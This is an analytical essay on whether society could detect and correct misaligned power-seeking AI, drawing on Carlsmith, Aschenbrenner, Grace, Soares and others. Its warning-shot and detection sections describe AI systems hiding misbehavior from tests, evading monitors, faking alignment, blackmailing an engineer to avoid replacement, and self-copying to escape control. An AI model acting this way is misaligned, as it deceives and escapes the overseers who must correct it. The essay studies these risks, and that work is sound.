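In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), a review of Carlsmith's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people are far too cautious about new technology. His main evidence was the response to Covid. Regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over a very rare side effect while a more contagious variant was spreading. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. He thought such trials could have made a vaccine available at least six months earlier and given a country that ran them a huge competitive advantage. He also cited nuclear energy and biotechnology, and expected society to take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that started to go wrong.

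Carlsmith replied that this was helpful to keep in mind, but that other cases seemed to point the other way. He mentioned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Aschenbrenner put the chance that correction fails at 20%, against Carlsmith's 40%. That change alone would lower Carlsmith's total from 5% to about 2.6%. Aschenbrenner's total was about 0.5%, mostly because he was also more skeptical about the first and last premises. He based his 20% partly on people's caution and partly on his expectation that AI systems would keep one another in check.

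The Covid cases also depended on an institution that AI lacks. Drug companies could not sell a vaccine until a regulator approved it, so the regulator could be cautious just by withholding approval. In most places, an AI company can release a system unless somebody stops it. In his later essay, Carlsmith proposed requiring AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, with a neutral third party certifying that they meet clear standards. He noted that this was vastly more than the companies have to do now.

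Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. Carlsmith writes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. Drug makers compete hard to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because customers, regulators and courts have raised the minimum standard. In his argument about deployment, Carlsmith has to explain why similar pressures might not be enough for AI.

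In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts used past cases in which people had held back a technology to argue for deliberately slowing AI. She wrote that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed the idea as futile or extreme, while enthusiastically taking on technical problems that might be just as hard. She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that concern about safety or ethics had drastically slowed. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, organized their own moratorium and then agreed on guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Countries with quite different cultures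 have barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement among them.

Grace also argued that the economic pressure to develop useful technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mold into a drug until 1939. She wrote that slowing AI could mean halting some kinds of work until they are safe, or moving money to less dangerous research. She tentatively thought such efforts were probably a good idea, and was surer that people should consider them.

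The record mostly shows delay, which is compatible with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Grace discusses in a note. Bostrom conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Delay helps with correction if people use the time to make AI safer.

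Some critics accept that a long-term ban on AI progress is possible but fear it would require a global police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this worry to Nora Belrose and to Barnett, and argues that governments have restricted other technologies without creating a global police state.

### When a forecast of a race produces one

People who expect AI to break the pattern most often cite competition, and Grace tests this reason with a simple game. Two players each own ten units of wealth, and building advanced AI costs one unit. If anyone builds it, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. If the world survives and only one player has built it, that player takes the other's ten units. The table shows a player's average gain or loss.

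| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 0 | −10 |
| She builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by matching the other, so her choice depends on what she expects the other to do. With these numbers, a player should build if she thinks the chance that her rival builds is above 20%. If both sides read a forecast that gives a 30% chance of building, both will build, and if they read a forecast of 10%, neither will. Carlsmith makes the same point about the United States and China, comparing their position to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays if the other side cooperates too. If each country assumes that the other will rush, that assumption can lead both to rush.

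The result depends on how dangerous the players believe AI to be. Below a 45% chance of destruction, building is better whatever the rival does, and above 90%, holding back is always better. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. At those odds the players in the toy game would race, but the game makes extinction only ten times as bad as the cost of building, which greatly understates how bad it would be. Carlsmith adds that a real player who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

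### How much the past can prove

Disasters that didn't happen are easy to collect in hindsight. A reader of Schubert's post said that testing for sleepwalk bias would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which is hard to gather. Another offered cases in which people failed to prevent or limit a disaster. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and many of its lifeboats still left partly empty. Before 2008, private traders trusted the authorities to prevent a financial crisis. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, only that they do so as often as others expect. A disaster is evidence against him only if people had expected somebody to prevent it, and he wasn't sure whether his critic meant that.

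Some of the feared disasters may never have been real dangers. Suppose that out of 100 alarming predictions, 70 were about dangers that would have come to nothing anyway, and people averted half of the other 30. Since 85 of the 100 disasters never happened, a historian might conclude that people are very good at preventing them, though their success rate against real dangers was only 50%. The predictors were too pessimistic about all 85, because they overestimated the danger in 70 cases and underestimated people's response in 15. Carlsmith's correction premise concerns a danger that has already proved real, so the 50% is the relevant figure.

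Schubert's own examples are hard to classify in this way. The year 2000 began quietly, which one would expect whether programmers had fixed a dangerous fault or the fault had been minor. Resource shortages raise prices, which gives people a reason to find new supplies or use less even if nobody has foreseen a disaster. No price rises automatically as an AI system becomes better at deceiving people. Marx's case is a better example of a threat that provoked a response. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck's government introduced social insurance in Germany partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Russia's rulers also made concessions, but not enough to prevent the revolution of 1917.

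Alarm helped to avert some disasters, perhaps including the one in the Imperial College projection. The record therefore shows what people do after hearing frightening forecasts. If forecasters used it to justify calmer forecasts, they would remove part of what produced it. In the worked example, the risk is 25% only because people hear a forecast of 25%, and it would rise if they heard a lower one.

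Speed and visibility matter as well. In an addition to his post, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily see whether it is coming. He gave the financial crisis as an example and, possibly, advanced AI.
- The danger is visible but not vivid enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
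- Conflict or free-riding makes people unable to act together.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He guessed that people don't distinguish enough between situations that meet these conditions and those that don't, which would make their predictions of sleepwalking too gloomy on average but not gloomy enough in the worst cases. Y2K was nearly the opposite of the worst case. Everyone knew the date years in advance, nothing was concealing the fault from the people repairing it, and each organization had its own reasons to fix its own computers. Misaligned AI could meet all five conditions, although a gradual takeoff with frequent visible failures would weaken the first two.

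### Which arguments the charge hits

Schubert's criticism is strongest against stories like Hobbhahn's, in which dramatic events produce no reaction. It also applies to anyone who makes an estimate that assumes no added effort and presents it as a prediction. Grace suspects that people thinking about AI risk have a related habit of treating any force above zero as if it were unlimited. On this view, a commercial incentive to build dangerous AI will overcome every obstacle, and a regulation that fails to stop every project is worthless.

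Carlsmith's argument already includes society's response. He mainly worries about systems that behave well enough in testing to be useful, and ordinary caution would not stop them. His estimate of the probability that correction fails may still be too high, but Schubert could only fault him for giving the response too little weight. The same is true of Ord, whose estimate of 1 in 10 also allows for people's efforts.

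The adjustment may then be small. In the worked example, moving ten percentage points of probability from no response to a strong response lowered the forecaster's estimate only from 17% to 13.5%.

The charge of sleepwalk bias also doesn't apply to arguments that assume a very sudden takeoff, but for a different reason. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI catastrophe, described a small team working in a basement on an AI that learns to reprogram itself. If such a system can go from harmless to overwhelming within weeks or hours, people have nothing to react to until it is too late. Barnett thinks this scenario now looks very unlikely. Evidence about human caution can't settle their disagreement, because it is about how AI develops.

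Yudkowsky has also argued that a response would not last. He wrote, in a passage that Grace quotes, that even if some leading companies backed off, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later, because computer chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. Grace answered that a year could be valuable, since public opinion can change quickly and safety research would continue, and that regulation often slows things by much more than a year or two. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about three decades, but it was much easier to enforce than a ban on AI would be, because AI work could be done in secret on rented computers.

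## Detection, consensus, capacity and timeliness

An extra year is valuable, as Grace argued, only if people can finish a correction within it. That requires four things:

- **Detection.** Someone notices that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways.
- **Consensus.** Enough of the people with power to act agree on what the behavior means.
- **Capacity.** They have a remedy and the means to apply it.
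- **Timeliness.** All of this finishes before the danger outgrows them.

This four-part split is a tool for analysis, and other writers divide the step differently. Carlsmith defines correction in two parts, noticing and preventing, and organizes his discussion around topics such as the speed of takeoff and the competition for power. Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking overlap considerably with these four. The split is useful because each condition can fail while the other three hold, and each failure needs a different remedy.

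### When a single condition fails

Carlsmith cites an experiment in which detection was the only difficulty. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms, which are programs that copy themselves with mutations. To limit how fast they multiplied, he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Eventually some programs evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, and so survived. Ofria didn't need anyone's agreement, could easily delete programs and was under no time pressure, but his test failed to detect the programs that copied themselves quickly elsewhere. Mutation and selection produced this behavior without any intent to deceive, but an AI system that understood what its testers wanted to see could do the same thing deliberately.

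The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather might keep rubber seals in the boosters from closing properly. The remedy was to wait for a warmer day. NASA managers found the evidence unconvincing, Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and seven astronauts died the next morning. The engineers had detected the danger but had no authority to stop the launch, and the managers with that authority interpreted the same data differently.

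In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Within days everyone involved knew that oil was escaping and agreed that it had to stop, but nobody had equipment ready that could close a damaged well a mile underwater. BP, the company responsible, lowered a steel dome over the leak, but it clogged with icy crystals. BP then pumped heavy mud into the well, which also failed. Engineers stopped the flow after 87 days. They could keep trying because the leak was not getting harder to close.

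The response to Slammer, a self-copying program that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, failed only because the program spread so fast. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. Network operators recognized the attack and knew how to block it, and Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but Slammer had finished spreading before most operators could act.

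### The time left

Suppose an AI system starts to seek power, and people could still stop it at any point in the next T months. The response comes in time if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < T.

If noticing takes 5 months, agreeing 8 and acting 6, the response takes 19 months. That is fast enough if T, the time available, is 24 months, but too slow if it is 12. With only 12 months, even perfect monitoring would not be enough, because agreeing and acting would still take 14. T is counted from when the misbehavior starts, so misbehavior that stays hidden for a year uses up a year of the time available.

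T depends on how fast the danger grows and how much of it people can handle. Suppose a system starts on one computer and doubles its copies every week, and people can find and wipe up to 1,000 infected machines. The system passes that limit after about ten weeks. Doubling people's capacity to 2,000 machines gains them one week. If their response takes twelve weeks, they need to be able to wipe about 4,000 machines, so responding two weeks sooner helps as much as quadrupling their capacity. If the copies doubled every month instead, a capacity of 1,000 machines would give people about ten months.

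The sum overstates the delay when work happens in parallel. For example, engineers can work on a remedy while officials are still arguing about whether one is needed. The sum understates the delay when a remedy fails and people have to reconsider the cause.

### One attempt or several

A forecaster could turn the four conditions into probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose she gives detection 80%, consensus 60%, capacity 70% and timeliness 50%. The 50% would fit the 19-month response above if she thought T was equally likely to be anything up to 38 months. The chance that one attempt at correction succeeds is then

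0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168, or about 17%.

None of the four numbers looks hopeless, but together they give the attempt an 83% chance of failure. Using that in Carlsmith's argument, in place of his 40% chance of failure, would raise his total from about 5% to about 11%.

People may get more than one attempt, but the attempts would probably share a cause of failure. A system that can cheat on the best available tests can do so three times, and a government that thinks the danger is science fiction may still think so next year. If three attempts were independent and each had a 16.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.832³, or 42%. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that people can deal with the system, in which case each attempt has an 84% chance, and that otherwise every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 16.8% chance, but repeating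 it adds very little.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 42% |
| Half the time each has a 34% chance, otherwise none | 17% | 35% |
| One time in five each has an 84% chance, otherwise none | 17% | 20% |
| All succeed or fail together | 17% | 17% |

Attempts against the same system also share the same T. Three full attempts of 19 months each would take 57 months, and the forecaster thinks people have at most 38. Later attempts could be shorter, since people would already have noticed the problem. They could also be more likely to succeed, if a failure that people survive serves as a warning shot that persuades the doubters. Raising consensus from 60% to 90% on the second attempt would raise its chance of success from 17% to 25%, before allowing for the time already lost.

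Multiplying can make correction look unlikely just because a forecaster has divided it into many conditions, even if each has a high probability. Eight conditions at 80% each also come to 17%. For the four conditions to give a 60% chance of correction in one attempt, which is the chance Carlsmith gives to premise 5 being false, each would need a probability of 88%. A forecaster can check such a product by comparing it with how often people have dealt with hard problems from beginning to end.

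### Climate change and the ozone layer

Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Climate change reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Writing in 2021, Carlsmith found it sobering that the problem was still unsolved and still growing.

Detection took most of a century, but it stopped being the main obstacle long ago. Some of those with power to act denied or played down the evidence. Others accepted it but wanted someone else to pay for burning less fuel. The second group's failure to act is hard to assign to one of the four categories. They agree on what the evidence means, so consensus in the narrow sense has not failed, but they cannot make one another pay, which looks more like a lack of capacity.

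The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985. A NASA satellite had measured the low values too, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as possible errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases, in September 1987, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

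Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that the gases it restricted caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so they only had to agree on a precaution, not on the full explanation. Capacity was also unusually good because a few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries later helped poorer ones with the cost. Even so, a United Nations scientific panel does not expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until around 2066. The response was in time because the damage was slow and reversible.

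Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to attribute than harm from carbon dioxide, which would help with consensus. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media to show how much attribution matters. When a self-driving car crashes, people know whom to blame. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its license and fell behind its rival Waymo, and safety problems contributed to Uber's failure in the same business. Researchers still dispute which social harms come from social media, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. If a misaligned system concealed its part in the damage, which carbon dioxide and chlorofluorocarbons cannot do,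 the harm would be hard to attribute, as it is with social media, even if it were dramatic.

### Whether rivals would keep AI systems in check

People who notice a dangerous system and agree about it must also be strong enough to stop it. Aschenbrenner thought they would be. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he described society as a collection of agents with bad motives who keep one another in check. One of his examples was China, which he considered very misaligned and which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Another was Amazon, which has great power and does not share humanity's overall aims. He thought competition and institutions had more or less contained both, and he expected them to contain AI systems too.

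He argued that a misaligned system would appear in a world already full of other AI. Specialized programs would defend computer networks against it, and rival countries' military systems would be ready to fight it. People could also use ordinary force, such as having the US Navy stop shipments of computer chips or destroying the data centers with missiles. He accepted that if somebody in a garage could suddenly build such a system in a world like the present one, "we are doomed".

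Carlsmith answered that Aschenbrenner was arguing against a different scenario, in which one system takes over the world. He worried instead that misaligned systems in general would become more capable than people and the tools people control, even while competing with one another. Competition among humans, for example, has not protected chimpanzees. He imagined a world of very powerful systems, each trying to maximize the clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched, but no human institution can compete with any of them, and the future fills up with whatever produces clicks.

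So competition among AI systems helps people only if people stay competitive themselves. Carlsmith thought they could either build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones or rely on other advantages, such as control of computing hardware, narrow defensive software, and misaligned systems that still do useful work under the right incentives. He called the second approach a "temporary fix, if it works at all", and suspected that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mostly about how much it was worth. A temporary fix makes T longer, but whether that is enough depends on whether people use the time to learn how to build aligned systems.

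They also disagreed about whether the checks would fail together. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all go wrong in the same way, and thought it would be easy to tell an American military AI to fight a Chinese one. Carlsmith saw an obvious common cause of failure. If nobody has worked out how to build aligned systems, everyone's systems will be misaligned, whether or not they cooperate. Relying for defense on systems that would seize power given the chance is risky, and anyone who wants them to win has a reason to give them more autonomy and resources. The same common cause makes the three attempts in the table above less independent than they look.

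On hardware, Carlsmith replied that training a system takes far more computing than running it, so a dangerous system might need only a small share of the world's chips to run. Officials who could cut off its supply might not be sure enough of the danger to act, or might face too many projects at once. He took some comfort from a slow takeoff with many systems, in which he expected complicated bargaining between people and AI systems that were not yet very powerful, rather than a single AI bloc united against humanity.

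Aschenbrenner's examples of China and Amazon have a limitation. Both consist of people, and part of what restrains them is that those people can refuse to cooperate. Amazon needs workers and customers, and the Chinese government needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders.

### Institutions that no longer need people

That restraint could disappear without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less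 responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government might end up in a similar position, with better tools for preventing protest.

Each AI system in this scenario may do exactly what its owner asked. There would then be no misbehaving system to shut down, so the scenario falls outside correction in Carlsmith's sense and outside premise 4 of his argument. Recovery would still require detection, consensus, capacity and timeliness, and Kulveit and colleagues see problems with each.

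A growing economy could hide the loss of human influence, so Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it directly, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. People who noticed the change might not be able to agree on stopping it, because companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Remedies could also backfire. For example, if the government distributed the wealth that AI produced, citizens would depend on it for their income, while it would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

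The deadline is also hard to recognize. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only when they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Elections and parliaments could continue after that point, in which case no particular event would mark the end of T.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a stronger claim about culture. People can in principle recognize that they are losing economic or political power, but they may never resist a gradual change in culture, because culture shapes what they want and the change feels to them like a change of taste. If that is right, public consultations, boycotts and elections cannot correct such a change. But people do sometimes recognize that a cultural change is harming them. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have slowly learned to see online radicalization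 and social media addiction as dangers. They fear that AI will change culture faster than people can learn, which makes the problem one of timeliness more than of detection.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies moving toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it, and that they leave out political movements, social conflict and the possibility that people will reinterpret their situation and change course. He is right that history rarely follows a trend for long, and a forecaster who extends every trend toward automation while holding politics constant has probably underestimated the chance of correction.

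Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it would fail. They would reply to Jedlička's historical cases that past movements had leverage because someone needed the people in them. A strike, for example, works when the factory cannot run without the strikers. On this argument, people have a strong reason to act while they still have leverage, and the outcome depends on whether opposition forms before or after most of the automation. Conflict also may not lead to correction, since a country could fight bitterly over AI for years without either side being able to settle the matter.

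### Preparing without a consensus

Narayanan and Kapoor consider expert consensus the least likely of these conditions. They think people who fear superintelligent AI and people who see AI as an ordinary technology have such different worldviews that evidence probably won't settle their disagreement. They propose choosing measures that don't depend on who is right. The main one is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

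Their example is a fraudulent email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief. Filters, safer browsers and staff training stop the message whether a person or an AI wrote it. These defenses require less detection, because nobody has to find out which AI system has gone wrong, and less consensus, because they are worth having against human criminals anyway. Other measures on their list, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, help with detection directly.

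Preparation also shortens the response. In the 19-month example, suppose officials had decided in advance what evidence would make them act, cutting the time to agree from 8 months to 2, and had a remedy ready that took 1 month to apply instead of 6. The response would then take 8 months instead of 19. If T is equally likely to be anything up to 38 months, the chance of responding in time would rise from 50% to 79%, and the chance that the whole attempt succeeds would rise from 17% to 27%.

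Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licenses, export controls or bans on releasing models that anyone can download. They argue that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure, because a society that relied on it would have no other defense if someone stole a model or training became much cheaper. They admit that some measures that would protect society against ordinary misuse, such as making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

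Resilience is a weaker answer to a system that is working around the defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, arguing that developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to look for lies, and require good performance in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Carlsmith objects that a capable enough system would behave well in minor tasks to earn that trust. Some dangers also arise before deployment, as when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 while their developers were still testing them.

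*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual effects at first do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down one's own defenses. This is some evidence that people can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the danger, as governments did in Montreal.

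A society can agree on a measure and still fail to carry it out. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how software developers survived the first internet worms by paying people to report flaws, automating tests and distributing repairs faster. They want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have far fewer security experts than technology companies, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. All of this requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organizations to do routine work well. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions look so tempting because a president acting alone can impose them on a handful of AI companies. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures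 both camps supported, such as transparency and outside audits.

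## Whether smaller AI failures would prompt a sufficient response

Governments sometimes fund precautions only after an accident. Much of the hope for correction therefore depends on AI systems doing something frightening while people can still stop them. A forecaster has to judge how likely such an incident is, and whether the reaction would be large enough and aimed at the right problem.

### What counts as a warning shot

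A warning shot is a failure that reveals a danger while people can still contain it. Here the danger is misaligned power-seeking, so the failure has to come from the system's own aims. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", so outsiders must also find out about the failure. If a company deletes a rogue program and tells nobody, the failure warns only the company.

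Carlsmith uses the term more broadly, for any misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in fairly weak systems. He expects researchers to provoke much of it on purpose, in environments they are confident they can control. But the system must understand enough to see how power would be useful to it, so he doesn't count false information from GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

Anyone predicting a political reaction has reason to separate staged cases from unstaged ones, and both from two other kinds of AI trouble.

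| Event | Example | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | A company's AI agent copies itself onto rented computers unprompted, and engineers find and delete the copies. | A system in real use had dangerous aims and acted on them. |
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers tell a model that they will soon replace it and give it a chance to blackmail an engineer. It takes the chance. | The behavior is possible, though critics can say that the researchers arranged it. |
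| Ordinary product fault | A chatbot invents a court case, and a lawyer cites it. | The product is unreliable. |
| Human misuse | A criminal gets a model to write software that steals passwords. | AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, whatever its own aims. |

Confusing these events leads to the wrong remedy. Checking customers' identities would help against the criminal, but not against the agent that copied itself. Real incidents can also fit more than one category. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were undergoing tests, but the companies they broke into were real. A reader of *Preparing for a warning shot* thought the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face was just what the essay had described.

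### The hopeful argument

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, briefly made the hopeful argument in a 2020 passage that Carlsmith quotes. He said that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. They presumably won't "plough ahead" building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and they will have time to work on solutions. Garfinkel added that nobody yet had examples of such failures. By his reasoning, a long period of gradual progress without any would be a reason to doubt that misalignment is a real problem.

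The argument depends on weaker systems openly showing the same tendency as dangerous ones. There is more evidence for this now than in 2020. *Preparing for a warning shot* cites laboratory findings of models that scheme or pretend to share their trainers' aims, and says these findings have already shaped the debate.

Aschenbrenner imagined a more serious failure, in which an AI system does something particularly scary but people defend themselves and shut it down. In his scenario, governments then impose a moratorium on such systems, and researchers use narrower but still very capable AI systems to work out how to align the dangerous kind. He expected plenty of opportunities for a failure like this, since any one of many deceptive systems might slip up or turn against the others.

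Carlsmith agreed that early, less frightening systems could help people learn to align later ones, and called this one key way things could go well. He also agreed that AI systems could help by exposing one another's deception, provided people found a way to reward them for it. But he thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would correct every AI power grab short of world takeover. An AI system that had escaped onto the internet and was quietly making money there might become one more problem that the world tolerates, like computer crime.

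### Recognizing a problem and solving it

Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to rely on warning shots, even if AI improves slowly. One of his reasons is that people may recognize a problem and give it more attention but still not find a solution, or they may settle for a fix that stops the visible misbehavior without removing its cause.

If an AI failure were so blatant that everyone noticed it and agreed on what it meant, the forecaster who gave detection 80%, consensus 60%, capacity 70% and timeliness 50% would raise the first two numbers to 100%. The chance of correction would then rise from 17% to 35% (0.7 × 0.5), so correction would still be more likely to fail than succeed. To raise the chance further, the warning would also have to improve people's remedies or give them more time, perhaps by drawing researchers into safety work or persuading companies to wait.

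### Stronger systems may fail less openly

Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable, even if no one has learned to align them, because a more capable system is better at telling what people want to see and which attempts to gain power they would catch. He compares this to how adults easily see through a child's lies but might not see through those of a much cleverer adult.

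A decline in detected incidents is hard to interpret because AI systems may have stopped misbehaving or become better at hiding it. Suppose a company catches its AI agents evading their monitors 20 times in a year, retrains them, and catches the next generation only once. A drop like this might be 90% likely if the retraining removed the tendency and 80% likely if the new agents are simply better at avoiding detection. A forecaster who started out thinking these explanations equally likely should now put the chance that the retraining worked at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, up only slightly from 50%.

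Open misbehavior might be too brief to cause much alarm. Much the same understanding may lead a system to see both the value of money and computers and the danger of getting caught. If so, Carlsmith writes, open power-seeking could be very short-lived or might never happen, even if AI in general improved gradually. Garfinkel's argument depends on this understanding developing gradually too.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives two reasons to expect some visible failures from fairly capable systems. First, companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its present aims might make a clumsy attempt early rather than wait and lose its chance. The essay acknowledges that a model would have less reason to hurry if it were confident of passing its aims on to its successors. Second, models' abilities are uneven, so a model could be excellent at hacking but poor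 at judging its own chances, and attempt something it could not finish.

### Carrying on after the warning

People who understand a warning may still go ahead if competition is strong enough. Carlsmith thinks that at some point practically every reasonably cautious developer could know that existing systems are prone to seek power in certain plausible circumstances, and others could still use them. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan military campaigns, but they would seize power if that got them more food. During a pandemic, many people would want to use them despite the risk, and politicians and companies that refused would lose to those that agreed.

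The example makes the temptation believable, but it leaves out what happens to the first company whose chimpanzees escape. Lawsuits, lost customers and withdrawn permits make a failure expensive for whoever caused it, as Cruise found with its robotaxis. Carlsmith notes, at Garfinkel's suggestion, that a company can also decide quickly to recall a product. These financial costs do less to restrain armies, and they do little to deter a company that thinks its rival was merely careless.

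### How wide the window is

In one reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith argued that an AI system would have to do something terrifying to bring about a worldwide moratorium on a broad, profitable and strategically important industry, but would also have to fail if people were to remain alive and in charge. He suspected that the level of capability at which a system could cause that much alarm without succeeding outright "might be a narrow band".

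How much this matters depends on how long AI stays within the band and how fast people respond. Suppose that each month AI is in the band, there is a 10% chance of a sufficiently frightening failure. Everyone notices the failure at once, so the response in the earlier example takes 14 months, or 3 if officials have prepared. The failure helps only if the response finishes before AI leaves the band.

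| Time AI spends in the band | Chance of a warning in time, if the response takes 14 months | Chance of a warning in time, if it takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 90% | 97% |
| 24 months | 65% | 89% |
| 12 months | 0% | 61% |
| 6 months | 0% | 27% |

The 10% figure is invented, and it might fall over time if systems got better at hiding. But the table shows that the width of the band and the speed of the response have to be judged together, because a one-year band is quite useful if the world is prepared and useless if it isn't.

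The edges of the band can also move. Better defenses raise the upper edge, where a system becomes unstoppable. The lower edge, where a failure frightens people enough to act, depends on what response one wants from them. In 2023 governments held hearings and issued orders in response to chatbots that had done little harm, so mild regulation may not require a terrifying failure. Carlsmith's band is narrow because he was discussing a global moratorium, the largest response proposed. A forecaster who thinks testing requirements and a few months' delay would be enough should use a wider band.

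### Soares and the lesson of Covid

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that even a huge warning would help. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. By October 2022, he wrote, people had tried valiantly and achieved approximately nothing. He reasoned that if the world could not ban gain-of-function research on pathogens after Covid had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, it would not coordinate on AI. He thought gain-of-function research had little behind it except half a dozen scientists who found it cool, whereas enormous economic forces favor rushing ahead with AI, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract.

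Soares considered the answer that governments may need to do only a few modest things for AI to go well, but said he didn't really understand this view. He had some sympathy for a second answer, that the sensible advisers may have been too junior in 2021 and will have more influence in a later crisis. But he said its supporters had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041.

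Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that Covid was only one example. He argued that governments are large and erratic and can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one, and suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope. Readers listed successes such as Y2K repairs, asteroid tracking, and the American program that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than all of these, so relying on governments meant expecting at least one to do better than any government ever had. The defender added that Covid had been the best available chance to test whether advocates could bring that about.

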